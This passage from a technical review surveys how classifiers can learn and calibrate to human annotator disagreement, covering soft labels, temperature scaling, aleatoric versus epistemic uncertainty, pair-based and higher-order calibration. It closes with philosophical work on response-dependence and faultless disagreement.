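|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 0.669 |

With all five seeds, every slower schedule did worse than fresh labels. With a new label every 50 epochs, each image had only four labels during training, so having too few votes may be part of the reason. It probably isn't the whole reason, because soft labels made from five votes gave a loss of 0.586. The network also spent the last 50 epochs fitting a single fixed label per image, with nothing to stop its predictions from moving towards certainty.

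### Networks that answer like one annotator

A network that has memorized disputed labels can still reproduce the annotator pool's proportions in how often it predicts each label, rather than in its probabilities. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) studied interpolating classifiers, which fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled the CIFAR-10 photographs as "animal" or "object", then changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 0.3. The most accurate classifier would label every cat "animal", because 70% of the cats in the training data still had that label. The trained network instead labeled about 30% of new cats "object". It made few such mistakes on other animals, although none of its training labels identified cats.

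Nakkiran and Bansal also mislabeled images of one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from zero to 100%, and the network made the same mistake on new images at roughly the same rate. The most accurate classifier would instead switch abruptly from one label to the other at 50%. In another test, images in each of the ten classes kept their label with probability 0.5 and received one of two wrong labels with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The network's errors on new images closely matched this pattern too.

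They conjecture that the proportions match within any group of inputs that the same kind of network could learn to recognize from the same amount of data. Cats are such a group for a good image network, but not for a simpler network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs, and whose errors weren't limited to cats. The conjecture also covers data without added noise. AlexNet, an early image network, names the right class for only 56.5% of the photographs in a large collection with 1,000 classes, but it recognizes nearly all dogs as dogs. Terriers make up 22.4% of those dogs, and the network labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though not always the right dogs.

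A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training item would behave this way. If 70% of the training comments that resemble a new comment are labeled "rude", the most similar one will be labeled "rude" about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjecture for this method, under a mild condition, and suspect that large networks do something similar.

Suppose a network behaves like this on many new comments that each divide the pool 70/30. It labels about 70% of them "rude", as a single annotator would. Its answer matches that of a random annotator only 58% of the time, whereas always answering "rude" would match 70% of the time. Running it twice on the same comment wouldn't reveal the split, because the randomness came from how annotators labeled the training set. To recover the 0.7 for one comment, a developer would have to train many networks, each on fresh labels,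 and count how many answer "rude". Nakkiran and Bansal report preliminary evidence that this works for individual images. If the developer instead keeps only the networks' most common answer, it approaches the pool's most common answer, and the researchers found that such ensembles reproduced much less of the noise.

These results don't show that cross-entropy had reached its minimum. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the networks' top answers, not their softmax probabilities, and found the same behavior in decision trees and other methods that don't use a strictly proper loss. The effect also depends on fitting the noise, since networks that they stopped early fitted less of it in training and reproduced less of it on new images. The label errors in their experiments depended only on an image's class, while human disagreement also depends on details of the photograph.

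*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) studies networks drawn at random from all those that fit a noisy training set perfectly. It proves that their overfitting is "tempered", meaning that noise makes them less accurate than the best classifier but doesn't reduce them to guessing. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) calculates how much a network must memorize to fit such labels. In the paper's worked example, this is 0.595 bits per training item, which equals the entropy of the labels given the input. By the same reasoning, fitting a label on a comment that splits the annotator pool 70/30 would require memorizing 0.88 bits, which is the minimum loss of 0.611 nats converted to bits. A network can push its training loss below that minimum only by storing information about individual votes.

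### Better labels or softer labels?

New votes can improve a network just by correcting wrong labels. Peterson and colleagues, for example, compared training on vote shares with training on CIFAR-10's original labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) object that such comparisons mix two effects, and they designed an experiment to separate them.

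The researchers used images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from a second collection in which a program had blended pairs of digits and a network had labeled the results. They recruited 480 people, and about six of them judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The majority label from these answers differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the blended ones. The researchers then trained small networks on the original labels, the majority labels or soft labels made from the same answers. Comparing networks trained on original and majority labels shows the effect of correcting labels, and comparing those trained on majority and soft labels shows the effect of keeping the disagreement.

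The table gives results for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, on test images on which the annotators disagreed. Accuracy is how often the network's prediction matches the new majority label.

| Images and measure | Original labels | New majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, accuracy | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Handwritten, KL from human soft labels | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
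| Blended, accuracy | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| Blended, KL from human soft labels | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

On the handwritten images, correcting the labels to the new majority vote didn't improve accuracy, so the whole gain came from soft labels. On the blended images, correcting the labels and then switching to soft labels each added 4.4 points. Correcting the labels accounted for about 36% of the fall in KL on the handwritten images and 62% on the blended ones. Comparing only the original and soft labels would have made all of this improvement look like an effect of human disagreement. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh avoided this problem by making their majority and soft labels from the same votes.

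Soft labels helped much less where people agreed. On handwritten digits that all the annotators read the same way, LeNet's KL was about 0.18 whichever labels it was trained on. The blended images originally came with soft labels from another network. Training on these gave the worst results for those images, because that network's uncertainty didn't match people's.

Pavlovic and colleagues chose small networks to prevent memorization, so the experiment doesn't show what a large one would do. Its soft labels also differ slightly from vote shares. An annotator could accept several digits, and an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes", so each person contributed a distribution to the average. Training on these labels moves a network towards that average rather than towards the answers people would give if they had to choose one digit.

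### Adjusting confidence after training

A developer who can't retrain an overconfident network can still adjust its probabilities, usually with temperature scaling. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident. The developer chooses the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy on a separate set of items, usually with majority labels.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* why fitting the temperature to majority labels gives the wrong value when people disagree. If annotators split 70/30 on a comment and the network already favors the majority answer, greater confidence always reduces the loss on the majority label, so the comment pushes the temperature down. If the temperature were fitted to individual votes, the comment would push it up once the network gave the majority answer a probability above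 0.7.

The first demonstration used artificial data in which two groups of points had undisputed labels and a third group's labels split 70/30. Fitting the temperature to majority labels improved the usual calibration score, reducing the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on majority labels from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points. But it also moved the predictions away from the annotator distribution, increasing the gap between the network's confidence and the share of annotators who gave its top answer from 6.3 to 9.6 points.

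On real votes, the same adjustment moved predictions closer to the annotator shares but did not make them match. The table shows the gap between confidence and annotator share, in percentage points, for two image networks and two language models.

| Network and data set | No adjustment | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to vote shares | Fitted to one random vote per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
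| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

These networks were initially so overconfident that even the temperatures fitted to majority labels were above 1. For ResNet-50, the temperature was 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and 3.18 when fitted to vote shares. More flexible adjustments fitted to majority labels didn't help. One that recombined all the logits left slightly larger gaps than temperature scaling did for all four networks.

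Temperature scaling with one random vote per item came within 0.6 points of temperature scaling with the full vote shares in all eight of the researchers' tests, four of which used skin images with simulated annotators. A single vote is weak evidence about its own item, but temperature scaling estimates only one number from thousands of items, so the errors largely cancel. Fitting one number also can't memorize thousands of votes. A developer whose network learned from majority labels can therefore correct its average confidence with one vote per item, if somebody kept the individual votes or can collect new ones.

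Individual predictions can be wrong even when the average gap is small. Suppose 90% of annotators label each comment in one half of a set "rude", and 50% do so for each comment in the other half. A network that predicts 0.7 for "rude" on every comment matches the average share exactly, yet every prediction is off by 0.2. Cross-entropy against the vote shares increases with such errors. For ResNet-50, fitting the temperature to vote shares instead of majority labels reduced the gap by about two thirds, but it reduced the loss only from 0.363 to 0.293. If the minimum is about 0.154, as in the experiments of Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, this removed only about a third of the excess over the minimum.

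A single temperature also scales every item the same way, however much annotators disagree about it. Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, trained a network on soft labels and had it learn a separate scaling for each item. This improved results where categories overlap and annotators choose between them more or less at random, but not on subjective tasks, such as recognizing offensive language, where the answer depends on the annotator's views.

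### What a network needs to reach the target

A network can learn to predict 0.7 on the rude comment only if its training data includes the dissenting votes. Without them, a developer can lower the network's confidence but can only guess by how much.

To recover the annotator distribution, training must average the annotators' votes instead of fitting each one. Soft labels average the votes directly, though with only a few votes per item the network may fit their sampling error. Drawing a new label from the votes each epoch has the same effect on average. If each item has one fixed label, the network has to average across many similar items, and it must either be too small to memorize their labels or stop training before it does.

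The network must also detect the features of each item that make annotators disagree, and experiments on CIFAR-10H suggest that this is often the main obstacle. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained their network on all the votes for 8,000 images, but on no other images, and it reached a loss of 0.510. Tao and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that had already been trained on a much larger image collection, and it reached 0.293 with only a temperature fitted to the votes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test images from the same set, but the difference in loss is about as large as the one between soft and majority labels. A developer who wants accurate vote shares may therefore gain as much from a network that represents the items better as from collecting more votes on each item.

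## Can a prediction separate divided opinion from ignorance?

A network that gives "rude" a probability of 0.7 may have detected that a comment divides the annotator pool 70/30. Or it may be unable to distinguish the comment from similar ones, so that 0.7 is their average. The same output minimizes expected cross-entropy in both cases. Two independent answers per item are enough to tell the cases apart, at least on average over the items that the network treats alike, but collecting more answers can't show whether the majority is right.

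### Three quantities that can all be 0.7

| Quantity | Example | Information that matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool that would give an answer | 70% would call the comment rude | More annotators | The vote share settles at 0.7 |
| Average guess at an unknown share | Half of similar comments have a share of 0.9 and half 0.5 | Training data that distinguishes the two halves | The guess moves to 0.9 or 0.5 |
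| Probability that a claim is true | A student thinks 17 × 24 is probably 408 | Evidence about the product | The probability moves towards 0 or 1 |

Asking more people only measures the pool's share more precisely. The share itself stays where it was.

A prediction of 0.7 may be an average that doesn't match the share for any comment. For example, sincere comments might have a share of 0.9 and sarcastic ones 0.5, and more training data may teach a network to tell them apart. In other cases 0.7 is the correct share, and more data narrows the range of plausible shares around it without changing the prediction.

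Suppose a student working out 17 × 24 hesitates between 408 and 398 and gives 408 a probability of 0.7. She then notices that 24 is divisible by 3, so the product must be too. Since 408 is divisible by 3 and 398 isn't, her probability for 408 rises to 1, but the share of people who would answer 408 doesn't change.

### Two readings of one distribution

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that language researchers read the same predicted distribution in two ways. Some take it as the model's confidence that its answer is correct, and others as a forecast of how people's answers will vary. Standard explanations of calibration permit both readings. One they quote requires an event with a predicted probability of 70% to occur 70% of the time, but the "event" could be an annotator choosing a label or the model getting the answer right. The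 two readings conflict in Baan's 2022 paper, where the oracle predicted every vote share exactly but scored poorly on calibration against majority labels.

Baan and colleagues argue that ordinary training does nothing to make a network represent confidence in its own correctness. Minimizing cross-entropy is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the network under which the observed labels are most probable. This yields a single function from inputs to distributions, and the loss contains no term for how wrong that function might be. At best, training on enough labels recovers the variation among people.

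This holds for uncertainty about the split, but ignorance still affects the output. A network that can't detect sarcasm predicts 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the 0.7 is well calibrated against how often annotators give that answer. The output doesn't show how much of the missing 0.3 comes from disagreement among annotators and how much from the network's failure to tell comments apart.

For this reason, Baan and colleagues want the predicted distribution to describe people's answers, with a separate mechanism for the model's own errors. That could be a second model that learns to predict the errors, or a Bayesian method that keeps a range of possible network weights instead of a single set. They make an exception for labels collected under prescriptive instructions. They say these labels contain no variation by definition, so developers can safely train the probabilities to express confidence.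 In practice the exception holds only approximately, since annotators with detailed guidelines in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues still disagreed about 6% of the time.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance in whatever produces the data, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Baan and colleagues match human variation with the aleatoric part and model confidence with the epistemic part. For a yes-or-no label the two parts add up exactly. Let s be the pool's actual share of "rude" answers for a comment, and let m be the average of s over all the comments that a network can't distinguish. Then

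m(1 − m) = average of s(1 − s) + variance of s

The left side is the total variance of a random answer. The average of s(1 − s) is the part due to disagreement about each comment, and the variance of s is the part due to pooling comments with different shares. If half the comments have a share of 0.9 and half have a share of 0.5, the equation is 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04. If every comment has a share of 0.7, it becomes 0.21 = 0.21 + 0.

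Textbooks often add that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, and several recent papers object to this. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss to show that the boundary between the two depends on the chosen model. The toss is random to somebody who knows only that the coin is fair, but a full physical description of the coin would make it largely predictable. The same is true of annotation. In the earlier example of groups A and B, giving the network each annotator's group as an input cut the lowest achievable loss from 0.680 to 0.325, so much of the apparent randomness came from not knowing the annotator's group.

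Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data can reduce, contradicts the usual measure of it. The proof uses a case in which all the training data comes from one region and the question concerns another. Suppose a developer trains a network on a million English comments and then uses it on a Welsh forum, where either everybody finds a certain greeting rude or nobody does. The network's prediction of 0.5 for that greeting reflects only ignorance, so its uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure. Another million English labels won't change the prediction, but one Welsh label would settle the matter. Young concludes that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on which data a developer can collect, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data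 would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. More training data therefore reduces the uncertainty about how opinion is split only if it bears on the comments in question.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two things. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, or the average spread of a model's predictions under different plausible weights. They propose starting from a decision and its loss, and defining uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the action that looks best to her. The reducible part is the amount by which she expects new data to lower that loss. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds uncertainty about whether the categories are adequate. For example, a form that offers only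 "rude" and "not rude" has inadequate categories when many people would accept either label.

Calling uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic doesn't tell us whether the question has a right answer. If 30% of people get 17 × 24 wrong, the uncertainty in predicting the next person's answer is aleatoric, even though the product itself is not random.

### Why single labels aren't enough

Suppose annotators would split 50/50 on every item in one data set. In another, they would unanimously label half the items "yes" and the other half "no", but the network can't detect anything that distinguishes the two halves. A developer collects one label per item in both data sets.

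Given what the network can detect, each label is a fair coin flip in both data sets, so the best prediction is 0.5 and the lowest expected cross-entropy loss is 0.693 in both. Every possible sequence of labels is also equally likely in both. With only one label per example, the developer therefore can't tell which data set they have, however many examples they collect and whatever loss function they use.

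A second independent label for each item reveals the difference:

| Two answers for the same item | Every item splits 50/50 | Half unanimous "yes", half unanimous "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 25% | 50% |
| One "yes" and one "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Both "no" | 25% | 50% |

A single pair that disagrees rules out the unanimous data set. If the items split 50/50, ten pairs would all agree only about one time in a thousand, so the developer would find out quickly.

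The same calculation works for other splits. Two random annotators both answer "rude" with probability s², and averaging this over the indistinguishable comments and subtracting m² gives the variance of the share:

| Shares among comments that look alike | One answer is "rude" | Both answers are "rude" | The answers differ | Variance of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0 |
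| Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 70% of comments at 1, 30% at 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |

Developers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty without pairs, by training an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions differ. In the 50/50 example, with enough data, every network in the ensemble would predict 0.5 for both data sets. A developer who took this agreement as a sign of knowledge would be wrong about the unanimous data set. Young proves a general version, in which the disagreement in an ensemble shrinks to zero while the actual uncertainty stays fixed. Training a single network to output its uncertainty along with its prediction doesn't help either. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that no loss on ordinary labels guarantees that this output matches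 the network's actual epistemic uncertainty.

### Training on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use ordinary cross-entropy to train a network to predict the table of pairs, that is, two annotators' answers jointly. With ten classes, the network has a hundred outputs, one for each ordered pair. The developer can then compare its prediction for one annotator with its prediction for a second annotator given the first one's answer. Johnson and colleagues liken this to letting a student copy from a neighbor, because a student who already knows the material gains nothing by copying.

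If every comment of some type has a share of 0.7, the first annotator's "rude" carries no information about the second, and the prediction stays at 0.7. If half have 0.9 and half 0.5, a "rude" makes it likelier that the comment belongs to the 0.9 half, and the prediction rises to 0.53/0.70, or 0.757. Multiplying the rise by the original prediction gives the variance:

0.7 × (0.757 − 0.7) = 0.04

The guarantee requires the pair predictions to be calibrated, meaning that among items with the same output, each pair of answers occurs as often as predicted. Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimated variance then equals the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the pool's actual share. They also prove a bound on the gap for most items. If the variance is 0.0005, at least 95% of the items with that output have a share within 0.1 of the prediction. The bound is loose when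 the variance is larger. At 0.04, the gap for those 95% can be as large as 0.89 under the bound, although no gap in the example exceeds 0.2. For two classes, they also show how to correct an uncalibrated network with a held-out set of pairs, without assuming anything about how the shares vary from item to item.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H. They trained the networks first on a version of CIFAR-10's training images with three annotators per image, then on half of the CIFAR-10H images, and tested them on the other half. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The networks without pairs got the same two labels per image as separate examples, so they lacked only the information about which labels belonged together. In the table, the predicted error is a method's own estimate of its squared distance from the vote shares, summed over classes.

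| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a type of network with a built-in uncertainty estimate. The ensemble's estimate of its error didn't change when the error nearly tripled, while the estimate from the SNGP network trained on pairs was almost exactly right both times. Training on pairs helped measure how far the network's predictions were from the annotator distribution, but didn't bring them closer. The SNGP network's KL divergence from the votes on the ordinary images was 0.15 with or without pairs.

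This separation matters even more for language models, because a true statement can have a low probability simply because it is one of many possible wordings. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. For digit 2506, which the model hadn't learned, it gave the statement that the digit "is spelled S E V E N" a probability of about 0.2%. When that statement was supplied as the first answer, the probability of the same statement as the second answer was about 2.4%. Dividing the first probability by the second removes the effect of the wording and gives 0.094, close to the one in ten expected for a digit that could be anything from 0 to 9. For the statement that the digit's name has five letters, which is true of 3, 7 and 8, the ratio was 0.28.

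If the pairs are calibrated, the chance that such a statement is false is at most one minus this ratio, averaged over the answers a system gives. The measured error rates mostly stayed within this bound. Some ratios were above 1, which a calibrated model would never produce, and a few malformed answers had ratios of about 10,000. Even so, discarding answers whose ratio was far from 1 left a rate of false statements similar to or lower than the rates left by filtering by probability or by grouping answers with the same meaning.

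### Higher-order calibration

Variance summarizes how shares differ among similar items, but quite different collections of items can have the same mean and variance. If half the comments have a share of 0.9 and half have a share of 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. The mean and variance are the same if 80% of comments have a share of 0.8 and 20% have a share of 0.3. One comment in five has a majority for "not rude" in the second collection, but none does in the first. Pairs of answers for the same comment occur with the same frequencies in both collections, but triples don't. Three random annotators all answer "not rude" 6.3% of the time in the first collection and 7.5% in the second.

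Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to any number of answers per item. Their predictor outputs a mixture, which is a list of possible splits with a probability for each. They call it higher-order calibrated if, among all the items that get the same mixture, the actual splits occur in the predicted proportions. The predicted aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average over those items, and the predicted epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of their splits from their mean split. Neither result assumes anything about how the splits arise.

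Nobody observes a split directly, so the practical version uses k independent labels per item and requires the predictor to match the distribution of these sets of k labels. Two labels per item are enough to estimate the average of s(1 − s), which is half the rate at which pairs disagree. Other measures, such as entropy, need more labels. As k grows, the practical version approaches the full one, with an error of at most the number of classes divided by 2√k.

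A developer can apply this to a network she has already trained. She groups items by the network's ordinary prediction, collects k labels for each of a sample of items from each group, and replaces the prediction with the list of vote shares from that group. Ahdritz and colleagues did this with a network trained on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels. They sorted images into 100 groups by the top class and its probability, then used half of CIFAR-10H to build the lists and half to test them. Estimates of annotator disagreement improved as k increased, with a clear gain beyond two labels.

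The images whose uncertainty the method rated as mostly epistemic showed things like objects from odd angles or in tight close-up. People identified them easily, so a better network could too. The images rated as mostly aleatoric were largely blurry or ambiguous, but a few that looked clear, including one of a cat in somebody's arms, had also divided the annotators.

The amount of labeled data needed rises steeply with the number of classes. To estimate the mixture for one group to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 8,200 items for ten classes and two labels per item. With ten labels per item, it gives 12.8 million. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiment worked with far fewer items, but they show why the paper lists the data requirement as a limitation. The guarantee also applies only to groups, not to single items. A prediction that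 half of the items in a group are unanimously "yes" and half unanimously "no" may be perfectly calibrated without indicating which half a given item belongs to.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, measure and correct the uncertainty estimates of networks that output a mean and a variance for a yes-or-no label. They add a little random noise to both outputs and then use pairs of labels to estimate how far the outputs are from the actual mean and variance of the shares. Halving the error of this estimate takes about four times as many pairs, and they prove that no method can do much better in this setting. The same procedure can correct the two outputs after training, as temperature scaling does for ordinary probabilities.

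### The second answer must be independent

Most data sets have one label per item, so a developer might use that label twice to make a pair. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair prediction from classes to numerical measurements, such as repeated readings in a wind tunnel, and proves that the method fails when labels are duplicated. The resulting variance is the total uncertainty, which still mixes disagreement with ignorance. In the 50/50 data set, duplicated labels would never differ, so the items would look unanimous.

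Two different annotators can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose groups A and B from the earlier example, with "rude" shares of 90% and 10% on every comment, each make up half of the pool. Two annotators drawn at random disagree half the time, which correctly indicates a 50/50 split on every comment. But if a project gives each comment to two people from the same group, they disagree only 18% of the time. The estimated variance is then 0.16 instead of zero, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the network fails to distinguish comments, when the differences are between annotators. Annotators who discuss their answers would have a similar effect.

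### Knowing the split without knowing the answer

Even with independent answers, these methods estimate only uncertainty about the split. Suppose a data set contains many multiplication problems like 17 × 24, and on all of them 70% of the pool gets the right answer while 30% makes the same slip, so two annotators disagree 42% of the time. A network trained on pairs would correctly predict a 70/30 split with zero variance, just as it would for comments that all divide the pool 70/30 on a matter of taste. Collecting more answers per problem would only confirm the 0.7. To turn this split into a probability that 408 is correct, a developer has to add an assumption about how people make errors, as Dawid and Skene did.

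Conversely, someone can be certain of the answer but very uncertain about how people's answers will split. A person who is certain that the product is 408 may have no idea how many people would get it right.

Johnson and colleagues define a "statistical hallucination" as an answer that the response distribution never produces. The answer 398 isn't one, since 30% of people give it. A network that had learned the split would give 398 a ratio of 0.3/0.3, or 1, so the filter that removed false statements about π would keep it. If everyone in a pool believed that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, the filter would accept Philadelphia and reject Harrisburg.

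The filter caught false statements about π because every training statement was true, so no annotator would have made a false one. Another experiment in the paper also used experts who were always right. A model learned to cross a partly frozen lake from experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe, but the model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the filter rejected routes over the lake and kept those around it. This is sensible when the experts are never wrong about the ice, but if they shared a mistaken belief about it, the same filter could accept a route straight over the unsafe patch.

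The X-ray example that Ahdritz and colleagues use throughout their paper involves both outcome labels and opinion labels. They first consider whether a bone will turn out to need a cast, then ask the reader to imagine getting a second doctor's opinion on each scan. An outcome label can't be drawn twice because, as they acknowledge, a health outcome occurs only once per patient. A second opinion is easy to get, but pairs of opinions measure how much doctors disagree about the scan, so two doctors who both wrongly judge that a broken bone doesn't need a cast count as agreeing.

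## How to tell whether a fact lies behind the votes

People can agree because they share a mistake or disagree because they have different standards, so the votes alone don't show whether a question has a correct answer. Better evidence comes from how people respond when somebody asks them again, shows them reasons or checks their answers. How to interpret those responses depends on what kind of fact there might be.

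### Three kinds of question

The product of 17 and 24 is 408 whatever anyone says. If every annotator in the pool answered 398, every annotator would be wrong.

For some other questions, people's responses determine the answer. A joke is presumably funny because it amuses people. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, something has such a property if and only if a certain kind of person would respond to it in a certain way in certain circumstances. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* gives the examples *humorous*, *fashionable* and *nauseating*, and adds that these words still apply to some things and not to others.

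The formula doesn't settle which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes them pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright builds on this contrast, in which only Euthyphro treats piety as response-dependent.

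If rudeness is response-dependent, a comment is rude because suitable people would take it that way in suitable conditions. An individual's judgment can still be wrong. For color, Wright requires an attentive observer with normal eyesight and good light, such as that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Somebody who judges a scarf by candlelight can get its color wrong. Likewise, an annotator who skims a comment, or doesn't know that the writer and the reader are old friends, can be wrong about whether it is rude. The votes are then evidence about how suitable people would respond, and a well-informed minority may be right.

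The main objection to defining rudeness by what suitable people would judge is that nobody can say who those people are without assuming the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against defining the conditions as whatever it takes to get the answer right. A shape is circular if and only if perfect judges of circularity would believe it is, but that doesn't make circles depend on us. It is just as uninformative to say that a comment is rude if good judges of rudeness would call it rude. A more informative description, such as "fluent adults who have read the whole thread", may pick out people who still split 70/30. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theory by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who accept that observers may disagree even in favorable conditions. In that case, the definition doesn't settle whether the comment is rude.

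Questions of taste seem to have no answer beyond each person's standards. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (Wright, 2021) observes that people commonly think such disagreements occur over food, comedy and some matters of social propriety. Whether something is rude could therefore also be a question with no answer beyond each person's standards.

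Kölbel also sets out the main objection, a short proof that no disagreement is faultless. Suppose one person believes that sardines are tasty and another believes that they aren't. If sardines are tasty, the second person believes something untrue, and if they aren't, the first person does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The same proof works for any other claim.

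A realist accepts the proof and says that one of the two is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel replies that the realist ignores a difference in how people treat disputes. Two people who count different numbers of chairs in a room assume that somebody has miscounted, but people who disagree about sardines don't assume that anyone has made a mistake. Another response is that each person is only reporting a preference, in which case neither is mistaken, but they no longer disagree either. Kölbel instead makes truth relative to a perspective. A person is then mistaken if they believe something that isn't true from their own perspective, and both people can avoid that.

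The impression that neither annotator is at fault is weak evidence that the question has no answer. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* points out that philosophers have cited the same appearances both for and against realism, relativism and contextualism (the view that the standard is part of what the speaker means). *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer 2011) argues that the faultlessness in these cases is compatible with realism. *In Search of Faultless Disagreement* (Zouhar 2014) examines three notions of disagreement and finds none that lets both sides be correct in the required sense.

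### Why "mathematics or culture" is the wrong test

Cultural questions can have factual answers, just as mathematical ones can. Whether a custom exists, for example, is a matter of fact. Suppose we ask ten people who have never visited a certain town whether guests there take off their shoes at the door, and seven say yes. The correct answer depends on what guests in the town actually do, so the seven could be wrong.

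Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-Dependence*, analyzes facts of this kind. On his account, something is popular in a group if and only if many people in the group like it. In some games, a team scores a goal if and only if the referee calls one. A song nobody has heard can't be popular, because popularity depends on how members of the group actually respond, whereas a stone nobody has ever seen can be red, because its color depends on how normal observers would respond. If the annotators are a random sample of the group, and each says whether she likes the song, the vote share estimates the share of the group that likes it, which is what makes the song popular. If they are outsiders guessing about the group, their votes are only evidence, like votes on a state capital.

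Some images have no definite answer either. A blurry photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but an even blend of a handwritten 3 and 8, like the blended digits that Pavlovic and colleagues used, has no correct digit for a sharper picture to reveal.

A single question can also combine several kinds. Whether a comment is rude may depend partly on whether its writer was being sarcastic, which is a fact about the writer. It may also depend on whether sarcasm toward a stranger is rude, and that may depend on how suitable people respond or only on each reader's standards.

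### Collecting more votes

Ariadna Pop begins a dissertation on faultless disagreement by observing that a persistent dispute about an ordinary fact, such as a building's address, is much more puzzling than one about taste. Many people infer that if a dispute persists, it cannot be about a fact.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) ran the best-known test of persistence in annotation in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five data sets and asked 50 people per pair how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. People answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After unreliable raters and unusable answers were removed, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

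They reasoned that if disagreement is just noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer, though the curve might be wider for a difficult pair. They therefore fitted two models to most of the ratings for each pair, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and tested both on ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs needed only one curve. For 20% of pairs, the flexible model had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. The answer for one such pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

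The second cluster is evidence that a new sample from the same pool would divide in a similar way, but not that both clusters are right. Suppose 50 people used the slider to judge whether 17 × 24 is 398, and some of them made an arithmetic slip that gave that answer. Their ratings would cluster at one end of the slider and everyone else's at the other. Both clusters would reappear in the next sample, so by this test the disagreement wouldn't count as noise, even though the product is 408. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski avoid the mistake of treating both clusters as right, since they ask only whether people reason alike and decline to define which inferences people should draw.

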